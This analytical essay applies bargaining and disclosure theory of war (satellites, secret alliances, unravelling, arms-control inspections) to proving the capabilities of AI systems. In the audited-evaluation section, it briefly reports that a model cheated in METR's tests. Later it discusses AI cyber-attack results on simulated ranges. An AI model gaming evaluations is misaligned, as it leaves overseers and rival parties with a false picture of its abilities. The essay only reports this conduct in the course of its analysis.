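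States with satellites also differ from other states in many ways. Early and Gartzke took account of alliances, power and distance, but a country that can afford satellites may have other advantages that make rivals reluctant to attack it. The first two countries to operate satellites, the United States and the Soviet Union, were also the two largest nuclear powers. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, argues that satellites steadied the competition between them by ending the severe lack of intelligence in the early Cold War. This effect is difficult to separate from that of the fear of nuclear war.

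### Ukraine in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a hard case for the idea that openness prevents war. In January 2022, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that there was little doubt about the Russian build-up on Ukraine's border. President Putin did not deny the build-up but claimed it was not preparation for an invasion. Early and Gartzke thought Russia would need a very large force to win without surprise, which "could give Putin pause". The American and British governments also published some of their intelligence about Russia's plans. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade, and on 24 February Russian troops crossed the border.

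The war in Ukraine shows the limits of this kind of openness. 360info notes that people watching the evening news knew more about Russian troop positions than many heads of state could have learned in earlier centuries. Early and Gartzke had acknowledged in January that satellites reveal what a state is doing but not why. Still, one war does not refute a statistical tendency, and Ukraine was not a typical satellite power. It had relied on commercial images and on information from other governments until the week of the researchers' article, when SpaceX launched a satellite for it.

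Nobody could observe how much loss Putin would accept, how well Ukraine would fight, or how much help it would get, and these unknown facts were probably more important than the known ones. Satellites and published intelligence mainly gave Ukraine and its supporters information about Russia, whereas Russia's worst mistakes seem to have been about Ukraine and its supporters. To correct those mistakes, Ukraine would have had to prove that it could hold out and that its allies would keep sending weapons, but much of the evidence for this did not exist before the war.

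Many Western analysts also expected Russia to win quickly, so Russia's error was not only the result of information Ukraine kept secret. Bargaining theory suggests that Ukraine's leaders should have been willing to make large concessions if they agreed with those analysts. Perhaps they thought their chances were better than the analysts did, or were more determined to stay independent than Russia realised. They may also have doubted that Russia would keep any agreement. Better information could have helped with the first two problems, but not with that doubt.

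### Alliances, peacekeepers and noise

In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used secret alliances to measure private information, since a secret ally makes a state stronger than its opponent believes. They found that conflict between 1870 and 1916 was more likely when states had secret allies. This measure is closer to Fearon's idea of private information than satellite ownership is. Its main weakness is that states expecting a war have the most reason to look for allies and hide them, so the danger of war might explain the secret alliances, rather than the alliances explaining the war. The data also leave out any alliances that historians never discovered.

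Dan Lindley's *Promoting Peace with Information* (2007) presents case studies of organisations that share information between rivals, including the Concert of Europe (the system of meetings among the great powers after Napoleon's defeat) and United Nations missions in Cyprus, the Golan Heights, Namibia and Cambodia. Lindley found that UN troops watching a buffer zone had surprising difficulty making the two sides better informed. Missions that helped to rebuild a country's politics did better, partly because they could refute dangerous rumours. Peacekeepers probably add little information where both armies already watch each other closely. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of the information from that of a mission's other work, such as organising elections or placing soldiers between the two sides.

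Openness can also make a crisis worse. In *The Surprising Logic of Transparency*, Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord (1999) compared historical crises and found that ministers, legislators and newspapers in an open society contradict each other in public. A rival that already expects hostility can confirm its fears by picking out the most aggressive statements and treating a quiet offer to compromise as a trick. This suggests that a state can reveal a lot without making its intentions any clearer, although the finding depends on their reading of a small number of crises and concerns open political debate more than open military facilities.

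### When uncertainty makes states cautious

Some evidence seems to contradict the informational explanation. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) describes research on how hard it was to predict the outcomes of possible wars across the international system. When this uncertainty rose from the 10th to the 90th percentile, with other factors held constant, the probability of conflict fell from 15.6 to 9.7 per cent. The expected number of conflicts a year fell from around 11 to less than 1, though the size of the effect varied between models.

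This uncertainty differs from private information because a war can be equally hard for both sides to predict. If leaders dislike risk, such uncertainty widens the bargaining range. The finding therefore fits the theory better than it first appears, but it also means that a general measure of uncertainty can't show how much private information there is.

Kaplow and Gartzke (2021), in *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, tried to measure uncertainty better by using publicly available estimates of countries' military capabilities. They expected uncertainty about a country to depend on the country itself and on its strategic environment. Public estimates are a reasonable guide to how hard a country is to assess, but its rivals may have much better secret estimates.

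Informational theories imply that rivals of unequal strength should face more uncertainty than evenly matched ones. Irajpanah (2023), in *Power, Uncertainty, and War Duration*, used text analysis on 188 US National Intelligence Estimates and found that analysts perceived at least as much uncertainty about evenly matched adversaries as about unequal ones. Using the balance of power to measure uncertainty might therefore misrepresent what leaders believed.

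Leaders can also feel more certain than their evidence justifies. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty makes peace more likely when the available information supports it, but can make war more likely when it does not. He finds that unjustified certainty is most common when leaders have no combat experience or when the officials who run diplomacy do not help make the estimates.

Overconfidence seems to be widespread. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and finds that they were overwhelmingly overconfident. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Sharing information would not by itself correct this kind of error, though these judgments don't show that overconfidence caused any particular war.

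### States choose what to learn and reveal

Researchers would have trouble working out how private information affects war even if they could measure it perfectly, because states choose how open to be. A state may open its bases to inspectors because it already wants peace. Another may stay closed because inspections would show an attacker where to strike, or because doubt about its weapons is useful, as Iraq and Israel both found. If closed states fight more often, secrecy may be the cause or just a sign of how dangerous their situation already was.

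States also choose how much to learn about themselves. In *Learning When to Fight*, Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) model a state that can secretly pay to learn its own strength, for example through a military exercise or weapons test. Its rival then makes a final offer without knowing whether the state has learned anything. They find that war is most likely when learning is moderately expensive, even though states learn less often than when it is cheap.

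The earlier example with many types shows how this can happen. A's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, and each side loses 0.1 if they fight. B now starts out knowing no more about its own strength than A does. It expects 0.35 from a fight, so A could avoid one by offering that much. But this offer gives B a strong reason to find out whether it could do better by fighting, since knowing would be worth 0.0375 to B on average.

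If learning reduces B's payoff by only 0.01, B always learns. A then offers 0.4, and they fight 33 per cent of the time. If the reduction is 0.03, B learns about 90 per cent of the time. A lowers its offer to about 0.37, because B might not have learned and would then accept, and the chance of a fight rises to 40 per cent. If the reduction is 0.05, B never learns and they never fight.

| Cost of learning to B | Chance that B learns its strength | A's offer | Chance of a fight |
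|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.40 | 33% |
| 0.03 | 90% | 0.37 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0.35 | 0% |

A researcher who compared the first two cases would find more war where there was less private information. Comparing the last two would give the opposite result. Private information is necessary for every fight in this example, yet its correlation with war can be positive or negative. Gibilisco and colleagues conclude that such correlations are hard to interpret as evidence for or against bargaining theory.

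A study of fifteenth-century gunpowder artillery by Tchaouchev (2025) found that uncertainty about how well cannons worked led to more conflict at first, but conflict declined once battles had shown what cannons could do. This is some of the better evidence that agreement about strength brings peace, because the battles gave different states similar information. However, that information came from actual fighting, and the states may have disagreed about an unfamiliar weapon without any of them hiding anything.

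Successful openness is also hard to observe, because two states that learn the truth about each other and settle may leave behind only an ordinary treaty. Early and Gartzke point out that governments anticipate the effects of new technology and adjust their demands, so a change in power may affect the terms of a deal without affecting how often states fight. This extends Gartzke's earlier argument that scholars can't easily predict which disputes become wars. Counting wars can therefore miss much of the effect of better information.

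### How far the evidence applies to AI systems

The satellite result should carry over best to conflicts that need large, visible preparations. If AI systems controlled armies or fleets of drones, satellites could still reveal a build-up and make a surprise attack less attractive. Satellites could also locate a large data centre, but their photographs would not show what the models inside could do. A developer might make a model much more dangerous by retraining it or giving it new tools, with no change visible from above. An attack on computer networks might need no visible build-up.

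Unlike many ways of studying AI systems, satellites also don't need the target's cooperation. If developers decide which tests to publish, a rival faces the same problem as researchers who study open and closed states, because the published results may come from the developers with the least to hide.

Gibilisco and colleagues' model may be more relevant to AI than to the states it describes. An army can't easily hide a realistic exercise, but a developer can run thousands of tests on its own computers. These tests are imperfect, as METR's wide range of estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, but they could still give the developer an information advantage. In the example above, making secret learning somewhat more expensive increased the risk of a fight, and only a cost high enough to stop it removed the risk. A rule that merely made private testing slower or more expensive might therefore do harm.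 This is a reason for caution rather than a prediction, because the model assumes that one side makes a final offer and that tests give a perfect answer.

The record of states contains the least evidence about resolve. None of the studies above tested a technology that could show what a government was willing to suffer, which was one of the most important unknowns in both 1914 and 2022. If an AI system could prove its resolve, there would be no close historical precedent for how its rivals would respond.

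The evidence on overconfidence applies wherever people still make the decisions. A government official who reads a rival system's test scores may be as overconfident as one who reads a report on a rival's army. An exact score could make the overconfidence worse, because the official may forget how much the score depends on the test and the software around the model.

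## When the ability to prove something makes everyone disclose

Verifiable disclosure, meaning proof that nobody can fake, would let a strong B distinguish itself from a weak one. Economists found in the early 1980s that once the strongest parties can prove their strength, weaker ones may have to reveal theirs too.

A party that discloses in this way cannot lie, but it can still leave things out or be vague. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of someone selling a one-ounce diamond. The seller may say nothing, or say that the diamond weighs at least half an ounce, but cannot claim that it weighs two ounces.

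### Four levels of strength

Suppose B has four equally likely types, which would win a fight with probability 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, as before. If A knows B's type, they evenly split the 0.2 they keep by not fighting, so B gets a share equal to its chance of winning. If B stays silent, A offers the average of the shares it would give the types that might be silent.

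If all four types stayed silent, A would offer 0.45. The strongest type would rather fight for 0.5 than accept this, but it can get 0.6 by proving its strength, so it discloses. A silent B must then be one of the other three types, and A's offer falls to 0.4. The strongest of these three can get 0.5 with proof, so it discloses too. The offer to a silent B falls to 0.35, and the type that would win 40 per cent of the time does better by proving its strength. Only the weakest type has nothing to gain from proof, so A can infer its strength from its silence and offers it 0.3.

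This chain of inference is called unravelling. A learns every type's strength, and nobody fights. The weakest type would have preferred A not to know, but it can't stop the others from disclosing.

Grossman illustrates the argument with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If a seller doesn't label a box, buyers should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples could have advertised at least three. Similarly, a label promising at least six apples means exactly six. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom reaches the same conclusion about a salesman whose customer assumes that anything he leaves out is unfavourable. Grossman's seller has no competitors and will never meet the buyer again, so the result doesn't depend on competition or reputation and could apply to two rivals in a single crisis.

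Each type only has to prove that it is at least as strong as it claims. This makes the argument more practical, because a strong party can fail a test on purpose, which makes weakness harder to prove.

Where unravelling works, the right to disclose can put pressure on everyone to do so. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, note that this concern motivated a 2008 American law that bars health insurers from basing contracts on genetic tests. If healthy customers could show their results, insurers might assume the worst about anyone who didn't.

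### What the chain depends on

The argument needs several conditions:

- B can prove its strength at no cost.
- A knows that B can do this.
- Everyone who sees the proof ranks the types in the same order, so B always wants to look as strong as possible.
- The proof reveals nothing else that A could use against B.
- A type that proves its strength gets a better deal than it would by staying silent or fighting.

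A also needs to check B's strength before they settle. Grossman's buyer can return a diamond that turns out to be too light, but A may be unable to take back territory it has given up.

The ranking condition fails if B wants different observers to believe different things. An AI developer might want customers to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is harmless. Its silence could then mean that the model is weak or that it is strong enough to alarm regulators. The condition also fails in Slantchev's model of feigned weakness, where a strong party may stay silent to keep the advantage of surprise.

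Proving one fact can also reveal others that a party would rather hide. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which inspectors who assess a country's army would also discover its weak point, so a strong country may refuse inspection and fight.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

A can treat silence as bad news only if it is sure that B has proof to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose disclosure would change their firm's share price but not its earnings. Celik (2014), in *A More General Framework to Analyze Whether Voluntary Disclosure is Insufficient*, explains that Dye's contribution was to allow that the party expected to be informed may not know the answer either. Investors then can't be sure whether a silent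 manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) considers an arbitrator who must set compensation using whatever evidence a plaintiff and a defendant submit. The arbitrator can check the evidence but not how much each side knows, and Shin concludes that the unravelling argument "has no force".

In the running example, this doubt can still lead to a fight. Suppose A makes a final offer, and only half of strong Bs have proof, which they all show. At q = 0.4, out of 100 Bs, 20 are strong with proof, 20 are strong without it and 60 are weak. A silent B is strong with probability 20/80, or 0.25, so A offers it 0.2. The 20 strong Bs without proof fight, so the chance of a fight falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

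At q = 0.7, the same amount of proof makes fights more likely. Without any proof, A would offer everyone 0.5 and there would be no fights. With it, 35 of the 100 Bs prove their strength, which leaves 35 strong and 30 weak ones silent. A silent B is now strong with probability 0.54, just below the 0.6 at which A becomes cautious and offers 0.5. A therefore offers 0.2, and the chance of a fight rises from zero to 0.35. A rule that made parties show whatever proof they had could cause these fights, because it would remove from the silent group the strong Bs whose presence had led A to offer 0.5.

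This problem could well arise with AI systems. A developer may not have run a particular test, or may have a result as uncertain as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rival can't easily tell whether the developer is hiding a poor score or has no score.

Even when B shows some evidence, A needs to know whether B has more. Milgrom's basic model assumes that the buyer can detect anything the salesman withholds. He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Someone who reads three test scores chosen by a developer should make a similar assumption about the tests the developer left out.

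### When proof is expensive

When disclosure costs money, the chain of disclosure stops partway down. Sellers whose quality is below some threshold stay silent, according to Celik's description of the result in Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982).

In the example with four types, suppose that proving its strength reduces B's payoff by 0.07. The strongest type would keep 0.53, which is better than the 0.5 it would get by fighting. The next type would keep 0.43, which is more than the 0.4 it would get by staying silent with the two weaker types. The type that would win 40 per cent of the time would keep only 0.33, so it stays silent and takes 0.35. A can't tell the two weakest types apart, but both accept its offer, so there is still no fight. If proof reduced B's payoff by more than 0.1, no type would offer it, and the strongest would fight.

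Jovanovic concludes that markets produce more disclosure than is good for society. If a sale would happen anyway, proof of quality only raises the price, and the money spent on proof is wasted. In a conflict, however, spending 0.07 on proof may prevent a fight that would destroy 0.2. Celik finds a similar exception in markets, where sellers may disclose too little if uninformed buyers would refuse a product worth having.

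### Who gets the savings from peace

Whether a strong B would accept a loss to prove its strength depends on how the two sides divide what they save by not fighting. In the running example at q = 0.4, suppose again that A makes a final offer. A strong B that says nothing gets an offer of 0.2, refuses it and expects 0.5 from the fight. If it proves its strength, A offers exactly 0.5. B gains nothing from the proof, so even a slight loss from providing it would deter B, and the chance of a fight would stay at 0.4.

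If they split the savings evenly, as in the military parade example, a B that proves its strength gets 0.6, so it will give up anything less than 0.1 to prove it. A can then infer that a B that offers no proof is weak, and they don't fight. More generally, if B gets a fraction s of the 0.2 they save, it will give up as much as 0.2s to prove its strength, so it has no reason to do so if A takes all the savings.

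A also loses from this. It gets 0.5 from a deal with a proven strong B but only 0.3 from fighting one, so it would gain by paying for the inspection itself if that cost less than 0.2. A could instead promise 0.55 to any B that proves its strength. But once A had seen the proof, it would prefer to offer 0.5, so B might not trust the promise.

Ali and colleagues study this kind of situation in general. If a buyer proves exactly how much a product is worth to them, for instance, a seller with all the bargaining power can charge that amount. The informed party can still end up disclosing everything, but it can also disclose nothing or something in between. Ali and colleagues show that any result the informed party could achieve by committing in advance to a plan for what to reveal can also arise, at least approximately, when it discloses voluntarily. The theory therefore doesn't predict how much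 a party in B's position will reveal.

### Proving less than everything

Vague proof can be better for B than exact proof. In the earlier version of the example with many types, B's minimum share was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.5. A offered 0.4, and the third of types whose minimum was above 0.4 fought. If one of those types proved its exact minimum, A would offer it only that minimum.

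Now suppose every B that needs more than 0.4 proves only that. A then knows that such a B needs between 0.4 and 0.5, and A's best offer is 0.5, because a lower offer would save too little to justify the risk of a fight. A silent B needs between 0.2 and 0.4, and A's best offer to it is 0.4. Every type accepts. Nearly all the types that disclose do better than they would by fighting or by proving their exact strength, and A's average payoff rises from about 0.52 to 0.57.

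B may also want to prove how strong it is without revealing why. Clifton separates a party's military strength from the details of its secret technology. If the party can reveal its strength alone, the unravelling argument still holds, even if revealing the technology would be disastrous. Japan could have used this kind of proof in 1904, when it needed Russia to respect its army without learning its plans.

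A trusted inspector could examine everything and report only the final estimate. Clifton suggests that AI systems might make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them send back only the information needed for a deal. Either method fails if the inspector or the copy leaks the details, and Clifton acknowledges that limiting what a party reveals may be difficult. The estimate itself can also be a clue. If B proves that it would win 60 per cent of the time and A had expected 30, A will look for the reason.

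### What an AI system could prove

Some claims are too broad for anyone to check. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A claim that an AI system would win a conflict is also too broad to check, but developers could prove narrower facts.

| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audited evaluation | A model reached a certain score under conditions the auditor controlled | Whether the model could do better, and whether its owner uses the same model elsewhere |
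| Cryptographic proof of an output | A particular model produced a particular output from a particular input | How the model handles other inputs, and whether its owner has a stronger one |
| Attested hardware | A genuine chip loaded particular software | What the owner runs on other chips |

In an audited evaluation, an outside organisation tests the model and reports the result. A model can fail deliberately, but it can't easily succeed at something beyond its ability unless it cheats, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in METR's tests. A well-run audit can therefore prove that a system is at least as capable as its results show, which is all that unravelling requires. An audit is much weaker evidence that a system lacks a dangerous ability. The rival also has to trust the auditor, which may be difficult if the auditor depends on the developer for access or comes from the developer's country.

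Cryptography can reduce the need for trust. The owner first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) without revealing them. When the model answers a question, the owner produces a mathematical proof that those weights generated the answer. If this is a zero-knowledge proof, a rival can check it without learning anything about the weights beyond what the answer itself reveals. The rival could choose difficult problems and confirm that the committed model solved them. However, producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model, so with large models the expense could stop unravelling early, as in Jovanovic's analysis. The proof also covers only the calculation it describes, and a model's performance can depend heavily on the software around it, as ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra showed.

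Attested hardware is cheaper to use. The chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a record of the software it has loaded, and a rival can check the signature with the manufacturer's help. The rival must trust both the manufacturer and the chip's defences. This is a serious weakness between enemies, because the owner has physical access to the chip, and researchers have extracted keys from some such chips by tampering with them.

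Developers could combine these methods. An auditor could test a model whose owner has published a commitment, and attested chips could later show that the owner is still running it. A rival would then know that the owner has at least this model, but not how many copies the owner could run or how well they would do in a real conflict.

Resolve, or the willingness to bear losses, would be harder to prove. If people decide whether to fight, inspecting the AI model would not reveal their resolve. If an AI agent decides, its resolve depends on its weights and instructions. Attestation could show that neither has changed since the agent was tested in a simulated conflict, but the rival would still have to work out how the agent would behave in a real one.

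## Capabilities that lose their value when revealed

In September 1862, during the American Civil War, a large Confederate army surrounded a small Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, had already refused several demands to surrender, since the Confederates would claim overwhelming strength whether they had it or not. He asked to see their army, and a Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns. Wilder then surrendered. Lindsey (2015) uses this story in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* to show that proof of strength can be easy to give and convincing.

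The Confederates lost nothing by showing Wilder their army, because he could do little with what he saw. An army of about 24,000 is just as dangerous to an opponent who has counted it. If the Confederates had instead been relying on a tunnel under his defences, showing it to him would have let him block it.

### What the opponent can do with the proof

Whether B can use a strength in bargaining depends on how A could respond after seeing it.

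| What B has | What A can do after seeing it | Military example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret that A can counter | Block it, often quickly | A surprise route of attack | An unpatched flaw in A's software |
| A secret that A can copy | Build its own version, usually more slowly | A new weapon design | A training method |
| A strength that survives being known | Prepare for it, with limited effect | A large army | A visible data centre |

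An unpatched flaw is an unfixed mistake in software that an attacker can use to break in. Once A learns of the flaw, it can repair its own machines. If the software is common, A can also use the flaw against anyone who hasn't repaired theirs, possibly including B.

Copying can hurt B even after the present dispute ends, because A keeps the method and may use it in later conflicts or pass it on.

### When revealing is worth it

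Suppose the strong B in the running example has a 0.6 chance of winning because of a secret flaw in A's computer networks. A fight is worth 0.5 to B, but A offers only 0.2.

If B proves its strength by showing A the flaw, A repairs it and B's chance of winning falls by L. A fight is then worth 0.5 − L to B. If the two sides evenly split the 0.2 they save by not fighting, B gets 0.6 − L from a deal. B could get 0.5 by keeping quiet and fighting, so it should reveal the flaw only if L is less than 0.1.

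More generally, if B gets a fraction s of the combined cost of fighting, a + b, it should reveal when

s(a + b) > L.

The left side is what B gains from a peaceful bargain, and the right side is the military value it loses. If A already offers B more than B could get by fighting, even when B reveals nothing, then B has less to gain from proving its capability and should reveal it even less often.

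| What B would reveal | B's chance of winning afterwards | B's share if it reveals | Value to B of hiding it and fighting | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An army that A cannot counter | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Reveal |
| A flaw that A can partly repair | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Reveal |
| A flaw that A can fully repair | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Hide it and fight |

In the last row, both sides would prefer any deal that gave B between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting. They fight anyway, because B would lose its claim to such a deal by revealing the capability that supports it. B is also more likely to keep its secret when each side would lose little by fighting. If each side lost only 0.05 in a fight, B would reveal its capability only if it lost less than 0.05 by doing so.

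The speed of A's response matters too. If A needed a year to repair the flaw, B could reveal it and demand a good settlement at once. But A might go back on the settlement after the repair, so the delay helps B only if the deal is hard to undo. Lindsey notes that if B's fear of A going back on the deal caused a war, the cause would be a commitment problem rather than an informational one.

### How states have chosen

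*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) studies military capabilities that may stop working once an opponent learns about them. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret because it feared the Soviet Union would respond, for example by making its submarines quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets responded, and the United States took years to recover some of its lost tracking ability.

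A state could announce such a capability without showing how it works, but its rival would probably not believe it. Green and Long therefore suggest that before revealing a capability, governments consider whether they have another way to do the same job and how easily the opponent could counter it. Both factors affect L in the rule above. A countermeasure does B little harm if B can exploit a second flaw that works as well as the first.

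Two cases from the early 1980s illustrate the extremes of how much a state can lose by revealing a capability. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The programme was hard to replace and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the United States had strong reason to keep it secret. In 1983, by contrast, the United States published intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. This revelation risked less because the ability to intercept the messages was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their procedures.

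Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* extends this argument to long peacetime rivalries. A display of strength in peacetime can bring political gains for years, though most earlier work held that states have little reason to reveal secret capabilities. Holmes (2020) explains in *Article Review 145* that such a display can attract allies as well as discourage rivals, which makes the better bargain worth more than it would be in a single crisis.

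Holmes also suggests that a state could prove its missile can hit ships at a certain distance but keep the technical data secret. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* examines how the United States selectively revealed information about several aircraft, including the F-117 and B-2 stealth planes. Green and Long describe how the United States apparently let the Soviets learn in the 1980s that stealth was effective, while feeding them false details about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. This is weak evidence that the deception worked, since stealth might have been hard to counter even with accurate information.

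Secrecy can also leave the owner unsure of its own strength. Holmes warns that a hidden weapon may perform badly if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. Green and Long report that players in classified American war games are often not told what secret capabilities are and have to trust that they will work. One participant called these capabilities "magic pixie dust".

### Hiding the plan of attack

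In Lindsey's model, everyone knows the size of both armies, but only B knows how good its alternative plan of attack is. B can prove this without spending resources, which the strong party in Slantchev's model of feigned weakness cannot do. But B may be unwilling to prove it, and war still happens.

A simplified version has two of Lindsey's three types. B can attack with a plan that A knows about or a secret one, and A must choose which to guard against. The secret plan is good if B is strong and poor if B is weak. The table shows B's chance of winning.

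| | A guards against the known plan | A guards against the secret plan |
|---|---|---|
| Either type uses the known plan | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Strong B uses the secret plan | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Weak B uses the secret plan | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If A knew B was strong, it would guard against the secret plan and B would win 40 per cent of the time. If A knew B was weak, it would guard against the known plan and B would win 20 per cent of the time. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and they split evenly what they save by not fighting, so B gets 0.4 by proving it is strong and 0.2 by admitting it is weak.

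Suppose A doesn't know B's type and guards against each plan half the time. A strong B would win 60 per cent of the time, so a fight is worth 0.5 to it, and it would rather fight than prove its strength. A weak B would win 30 per cent of the time, because A sometimes guards against the wrong plan. A fight is worth 0.2 to a weak B, the same as admitting its weakness, so some weak Bs fight too, and A can't conclude that a B that fights is strong.

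If 5 per cent of Bs are strong, they all fight in equilibrium, along with twice as many weak ones, so the chance of a fight is 15 per cent. A could prevent these fights by opening with an offer of at least 0.25. But that would give the many weak Bs more than the 0.2 they would have settled for, so A opens with a lower offer and risks a fight.

Lindsey's example of a strong party is the United States in the Gulf War of 1991. American planners expected about 10,000 dead and wounded in a direct assault on Kuwait, and Iraqi commanders thought losses in the thousands would make the United States negotiate. The Americans secretly planned to go around through the desert to the west instead, where they expected 3,000 to 5,000 casualties. They could have proved this was possible by inviting Iraq to buy a commercial satellite navigation receiver and drive a few vehicles across the desert, but Iraq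 could then have moved its best troops to meet the attack.

A weaker party can gain from being overestimated. In 1756 France pretended to prepare an invasion across the English Channel, although it had no troop transports in its Channel ports. Britain feared an invasion and kept an unnecessarily strong fleet at home. The French then captured Minorca, a poorly defended British island in the Mediterranean.

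Both cases show why a state would hide its plans, but not that disclosure would have led to a settlement. Iraq's foreign minister had refused even to accept a letter from President Bush. There is better evidence that this kind of secrecy is common. Lindsey cites Barton Whaley's survey of 63 attempted surprise attacks from 1914 to 1968, nearly three quarters of which involved surprise about where the attack would come.

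### Why arms control is rare

The need to keep secrets can also stop rivals from agreeing to limit their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that arming is as puzzling as war, because both sides could agree to the same outcome and save the expense. People often explain the lack of agreements by the fear of secret cheating, which a state could remove by letting its rival inspect everything. Coe and Vaynman argue that the state refuses because inspectors who check a base for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it.

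In their model, B may arm, and A may respond by attacking or by arming too. Let t be the chance that A detects B's arming in any one period. It must be high enough to deter B from cheating, but not so high that A learns enough about B's defences to prefer a fight to the deal. If A cannot monitor B well enough from outside, a deal with inspections is possible if and only if the lowest t that deters cheating is no higher than the highest t that is safe for B. The highest safe t is the largest one for which

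1 + δW(t) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

Peace must be worth at least as much as the two sides' alternatives combined. The disputed prize is worth 1 in each period, and δ is the value of the next period relative to this one, so the right side is the total value of lasting peace. On the left, W(t) is the value of conflict to A when B is open enough to give a detection chance of t. Apart from the 1 for the current period, the other terms on the left represent what B could get by shutting out the inspectors and arming. This reduces B's payoff by k and succeeds with probability λ. If B succeeds in arming, conflict is worth N to it, and if it fails, it is left with V, the value of having no deal.

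Suppose peace is worth 1 in total and B could get 0.45 by shutting out the inspectors and arming, so A can have at most 0.55. A fight is worth 0.4 + 0.3t to A, where t is the chance that inspectors detect cheating, because better inspections also tell A more about B's defences. A will therefore keep the deal only if t is at most 0.5. If deterring B from cheating takes a detection chance of 0.6, no deal is possible. If the inspectors learned less about B's defences, so that a fight was worth only 0.4 + 0.2t to A, B could safely allow a detection chance of up to 0.75, which is more than the 0.6 needed.

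Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily see under construction, but not armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it didn't want other countries to find out. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites. They banned land-based intermediate-range missiles after negotiators found a less intrusive method. It included a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

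Other writers look for the cause elsewhere. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) doubts that hostile powers are willing to limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks we should ask why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to verify an agreement. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, describes states that negotiate to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or make war less likely.

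Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, and that with good enough monitoring neither side needs to trust the other. This is convincing if a state values its weapons only for their effect on one rival, because the rival could offer it better terms instead, but less so if the state also wants to use them against others. Their account of Iraq before the 2003 war has a similar weakness. They show that Saddam Hussein had good reason to fear inspections, since the same office hid his weapons programmes and protected him from assassination. But full inspections would have prevented the war only if the United States had been willing to leave a disarmed Saddam in power, and it was already helping his opponents try to overthrow him.

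AI has several of the features that Coe and Vaynman say make monitoring dangerous. Companies use the same chips for civilian and military work, and an inspector who examined a model closely might learn how to copy it. Satellites could help monitor a limit on large data centres, but monitoring a limit on what the models inside may do would probably require inspections that expose much more.

### Cyber capability as a perishable secret

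Cyber attacks are the clearest case of an AI capability that loses value when revealed. If B's system has found a flaw that lets it into A's networks, B faces the choice in the last row of the earlier table. Some proposed agreements would avoid this by letting A inspect the flaw and then forget it.

The ability of B's system to find flaws in A's networks lasts longer than any one flaw. If the system can find a replacement within days, B loses little by revealing one flaw as proof. However, A may have a similar system and use it to find and fix flaws in its own networks, so B could run out of replacements.

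Simply announcing the skill may also lead to countermeasures. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that when Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. L is therefore probably above zero even for a general skill, though lower than for a specific flaw.

### Demonstrations on neutral targets

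B can prove a general skill on a test range, an artificial network built for practice attacks. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, built one called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version completed it in 6 of 10, and also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on separate expert-level hacking tasks.

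These results are strong evidence that the model can carry out a long attack without human help, and they don't reveal any particular flaw in a real opponent's networks. A developer could therefore use them to support its claims without revealing its secrets.

The ranges leave a lot unproved about a conflict with A. AISI describes them as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has initial access. A's networks would have people and software trying to detect and stop the attack, and B would first have to get in. Even if B could get in, the range would not show how much damage it could cause or whether that damage would decide the conflict.

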